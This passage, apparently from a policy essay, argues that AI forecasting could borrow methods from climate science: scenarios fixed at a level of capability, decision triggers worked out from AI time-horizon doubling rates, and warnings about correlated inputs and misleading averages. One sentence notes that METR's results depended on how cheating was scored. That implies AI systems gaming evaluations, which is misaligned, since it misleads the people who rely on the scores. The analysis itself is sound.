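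AI forecasters could also describe the effects of a given capability regardless of when it arrives, as climate scientists do for 2 °C of warming. Part of the disagreement about dates comes from definitions. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Specifying the capability first would at least ensure that everyone was discussing the same systems.

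The British scenarios show what this would look like, because some of them share a level of capability. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both have the lowest capability score, 1, but security scores 4 in Slow Burn and 2 in Open Frontier, where freely downloadable systems nearly match the best commercial ones and criminals use them widely. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a level of capability, at which AI can do most of the work of a remote employee. In Augmented Growth, humans still oversee most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in Transformation Economy, AI displaces a large proportion of office and professional workers by 2030.

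Forecasts of AI's effects that assume the same level of capability still disagree much more than climate projections that assume the same level of global warming. Heat extremes depend closely on how much the planet has warmed, whereas AI's effect on jobs depends heavily on laws, prices and public trust. Government planners can influence these factors, so it is worth showing them how much outcomes differ at the same level of capability.

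### Stress tests and trigger points

Without waiting for better forecasts, AI planners could adopt the methods that start from a decision. The Government Office for Science says departments have already used its earlier scenarios to test policies. The Office leaves British government action out of its scenarios so that departments can add their own. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is.

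Decision scaling and adaptation pathways require a planner to go beyond discussing scenarios by naming a failure, working out how long the remedy takes and calculating backwards to when work must begin. Suppose a government wants a centre for testing AI systems to be ready before any system can complete a software project that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours. The centre takes 18 months to set up. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will double 4.5 times in that period, or grow about 23-fold, so work must begin when the horizon reaches 7 hours. If it doubles every seven months, work can wait until the horizon reaches 28 hours.

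With a time horizon of 12 hours reported for February 2026, a government that expected time horizons to double every four months was already late to act, while one that expected doubling every seven months still had time. Officials would also have to decide how to score cheating before choosing a trigger, because METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol fell above or below the 28-hour threshold depending on the scoring.

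Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if more than half of AI research is automated. They also doubt that "trip wires" that set off automatic responses would work. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. A trigger that only calls for a review is easier to agree on, but officials can hold the review and do nothing. The Thames plan avoids this by giving each trigger a list of works and a lead time. An AI plan would need a budget and a responsible agency to do the same.

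Measuring the automation of research also depends on the AI companies, because only they know how many experiments and how much code their systems produce. The RAND team proposes that companies record this data, which they could later share with regulators, in standard formats. The team expects companies to hesitate, since one that reports alone exposes itself to competitors and to new rules.

### The case against copying climate science

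Climate science's practices are slow for a field that changes as fast as AI. The British government's first AI scenarios date from 2023, but it published them only in April 2025. Hobbs and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in October 2025 and published in February 2026. By then, METR's longest measured time horizon was several times that of the best systems of the previous summer, and on that measure their slowest scenario was already out of date. CFG estimates that one or two months can change the projected paths substantially. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, needed two updates within a year of its first edition. Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual reports would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They add that most of their own proposals would not matter under the shortest timelines.

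This is a strong argument against copying the IPCC's line-by-line approval but a weaker one against sharing inputs. A table of spending and chip supply doesn't need international approval, and its maintainers could publish a new version every few months and keep the old ones available for comparison.

A shared table can also spread an error to everyone who uses it, and AI forecasters already share reviewers and estimates. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, and Dexter Docherty, who worked closely with him, gave feedback on CFG's scenarios, as did Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. CFG based its upper limits for compute partly on estimates from Kokotajlo and Lifland's project, and RAND thanks Kokotajlo for comments. According to OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the OECD scenarios contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which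 the British scenarios cite. This is ordinary scholarly exchange, but it means that four agreeing documents are not four independent pieces of evidence. It also weakens RAND's argument that the move to earlier dates is a stronger signal because several independent methods agree on it. The RAND team itself warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors.

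An organiser of shared scenarios could reduce this risk by asking each modelling team for an extra run with its own preferred inputs. Comparing the two sets of runs would show how much of the teams' agreement comes from the shared inputs.

Official numbers also attract political attacks, as the withdrawal of the US social cost of carbon showed. A government forecast of jobs lost to AI would probably face similar attacks, and companies raising money would have reasons to push for a higher or lower number. A forecast can also affect the outcome it predicts, since optimistic predictions attract investment. Several publishers are harder to silence than one, and RAND recommends spreading the checking of AI models across universities, governments and international partners.

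### Habits to leave behind

AI forecasters should not average models or scenarios with equal weights unless they can justify those weights. Equal weights on the four OECD scenarios give a 25% chance that progress accelerates and a 50% chance that it slows or stops, while equal weights on the five official British scenarios give 20% and 40%. These figures are arbitrary because neither team chose its scenarios to represent equal shares of probability. CFG left out futures in which powerful, freely available AI causes no large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because it thought such futures unlikely. Counting its scenarios would therefore overstate the risk of misuse.

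Averaging dates can be just as misleading. Sarma and colleagues describe one group of experts who expect AGI by the early 2030s because present methods need only more compute, and another who expect it in the 2050s or later because those methods will reach a limit. The average falls around 2040, which neither group expects. A planner learns more from seeing both forecasts and the evidence that would decide between them, such as whether much larger training runs improve performance on truly new problems.

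Scenario names can also mislead readers about likelihood. Many readers took a high-emissions pathway to be the expected future because it was called "business as usual", and the title of one OECD scenario, "Progress Continues", could easily have the same effect. In it, AI systems complete month-long professional tasks by 2030, and the paper gives this scenario no higher probability than a halt in progress. A descriptive title such as "month-long tasks by 2030" would not imply that this outcome is the default.
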